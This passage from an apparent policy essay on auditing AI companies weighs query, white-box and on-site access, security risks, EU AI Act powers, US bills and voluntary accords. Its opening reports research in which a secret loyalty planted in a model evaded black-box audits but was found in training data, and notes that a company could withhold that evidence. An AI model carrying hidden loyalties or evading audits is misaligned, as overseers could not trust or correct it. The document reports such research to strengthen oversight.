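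Training data can also reveal faults that queries miss. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that query-only audits missed a loyalty planted in a model when the auditors didn't know whom it served, and usually missed it even when they did. A review of the training data turned up the examples that had taught the loyalty. Such a review is the closest AI equivalent to finding a fault through a records request, and it has the same weakness, because a company that planted the behavior on purpose could leave those examples out of the data it handed over.

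All these experiments used models much weaker than today's leading ones, and the researchers added the hidden behavior through brief extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviors added this way may be easier to find than ones that develop gradually. The studies also compared only ways of examining a model, which is part of what an inspector would want to examine. None tested what an examiner gains from interviewing staff or visiting the company.

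### The case against deeper access

An inspector cannot take a factory away, but someone who copies a model's weights has the most valuable part of the product. A thief could run the model without the company's filters and retrain it to ignore its safety training. Even partial access carries some risk, since Charnock and colleagues note that the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal details of its design. An evaluator could also misuse a version that does not refuse harmful requests, or carry know-how from one company to a competitor. Company staff also have to spend time arranging and supervising the work.

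Deeper access does not reliably produce better findings, which makes these drawbacks harder to accept. The AuditBench results suggest that, for now, an examiner may gain more from better queries than from a view of the model's internal activity. The results on retraining and training data are more favorable to deeper access, though neither kind of access requires the company to give away its weights. The balance may also shift, since Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help using their tools, and the agent they tested was a small model even at the time.

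A company can also let examiners inspect material without letting them take it away. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let examiners run some white-box tests through a restricted API, or it can invite them into a secure room. Charnock and colleagues describe document rooms, escorts and background checks as routine in other industries, citing the MHRA among their examples. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some members of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Those members could also check material for remote examiners, much as QUAMED's helpers in the warehouses checked documents for an expert watching by video.

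This weakens the security argument against visits. An examiner who interviews staff and reads safety records at the company's office doesn't need a copy of the weights, and may pose less risk of theft than a remote examiner with extensive access to the model's internals. The security argument is strongest against handing over the weights, which few proposals for deeper access require.

But visits would not make deception impossible. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and at the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. They judge that the top two levels are not yet technically or organizationally feasible. They recommend that the leading developers aim soon for the second level, where auditors would see more confidential information and rely less on the company's statements than they do now.

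### Powers and promises in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission two relevant powers over general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 91 lets it request documents and information from the developer, much as the FDA requests records from a factory. Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself if that information is not enough, or to investigate serious risks that could spread across the EU. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. Under the Act, these powers were to apply from August 2, 2026.

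Together the two articles go well beyond API-only access, since the Commission can compare what a company has written about a model with how the model behaves. Neither mentions visits to the company's offices. The equivalent in drug regulation would be a records request and product testing, with some scope to look inside the product.

The EU's code of practice for these models also calls on companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but does not define the term. Charnock and colleagues suggest that query access would meet the code's lowest standard and white-box access its highest. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less.

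In the United States, the proposal closest to an on-site inspection is the SAFE AI Act, an outline of which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published on November 19, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. The bill would also require safety plans and incident reports, with civil penalties for violations, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026).

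That would cover internal use, which an outsider with an API cannot see. How much the evaluators learned would still depend on what else they could examine. If they could only query the model, working in the company's office would tell them little more than working remotely. The timetable is another weakness. The government could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider far too long given the pace of AI progress.

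Two rival bills, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, would leave the testing to independent organizations. MONITOR would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Needing approval could make companies more cooperative even where access is voluntary, just as a pending application gave drug companies a reason to agree to live video.

For now, US oversight relies heavily on voluntary commitments. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that six companies signed an accord with President Trump on September 29, 2026, on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and "police yourselves". The accord set no dates, but the White House announced some in December. *White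 House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31. They are also due to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by the end of January 2027.

The deadlines Stan lists don't cover what the auditors may examine or when they must finish. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves, whereas FDA investigators work for the government. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties to the companies, and they want standard terms that stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. Without such rules, a company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that only tests its public models through an API.

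Massachusetts could require outside testing before Congress does. According to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), the state Senate has passed a provision requiring independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risks. The provision is in the Senate's version of an economic development bill but not the House's. Negotiators have been working on a compromise since July 30, and the bill will lapse unless both chambers pass a final version by January 5, 2027.
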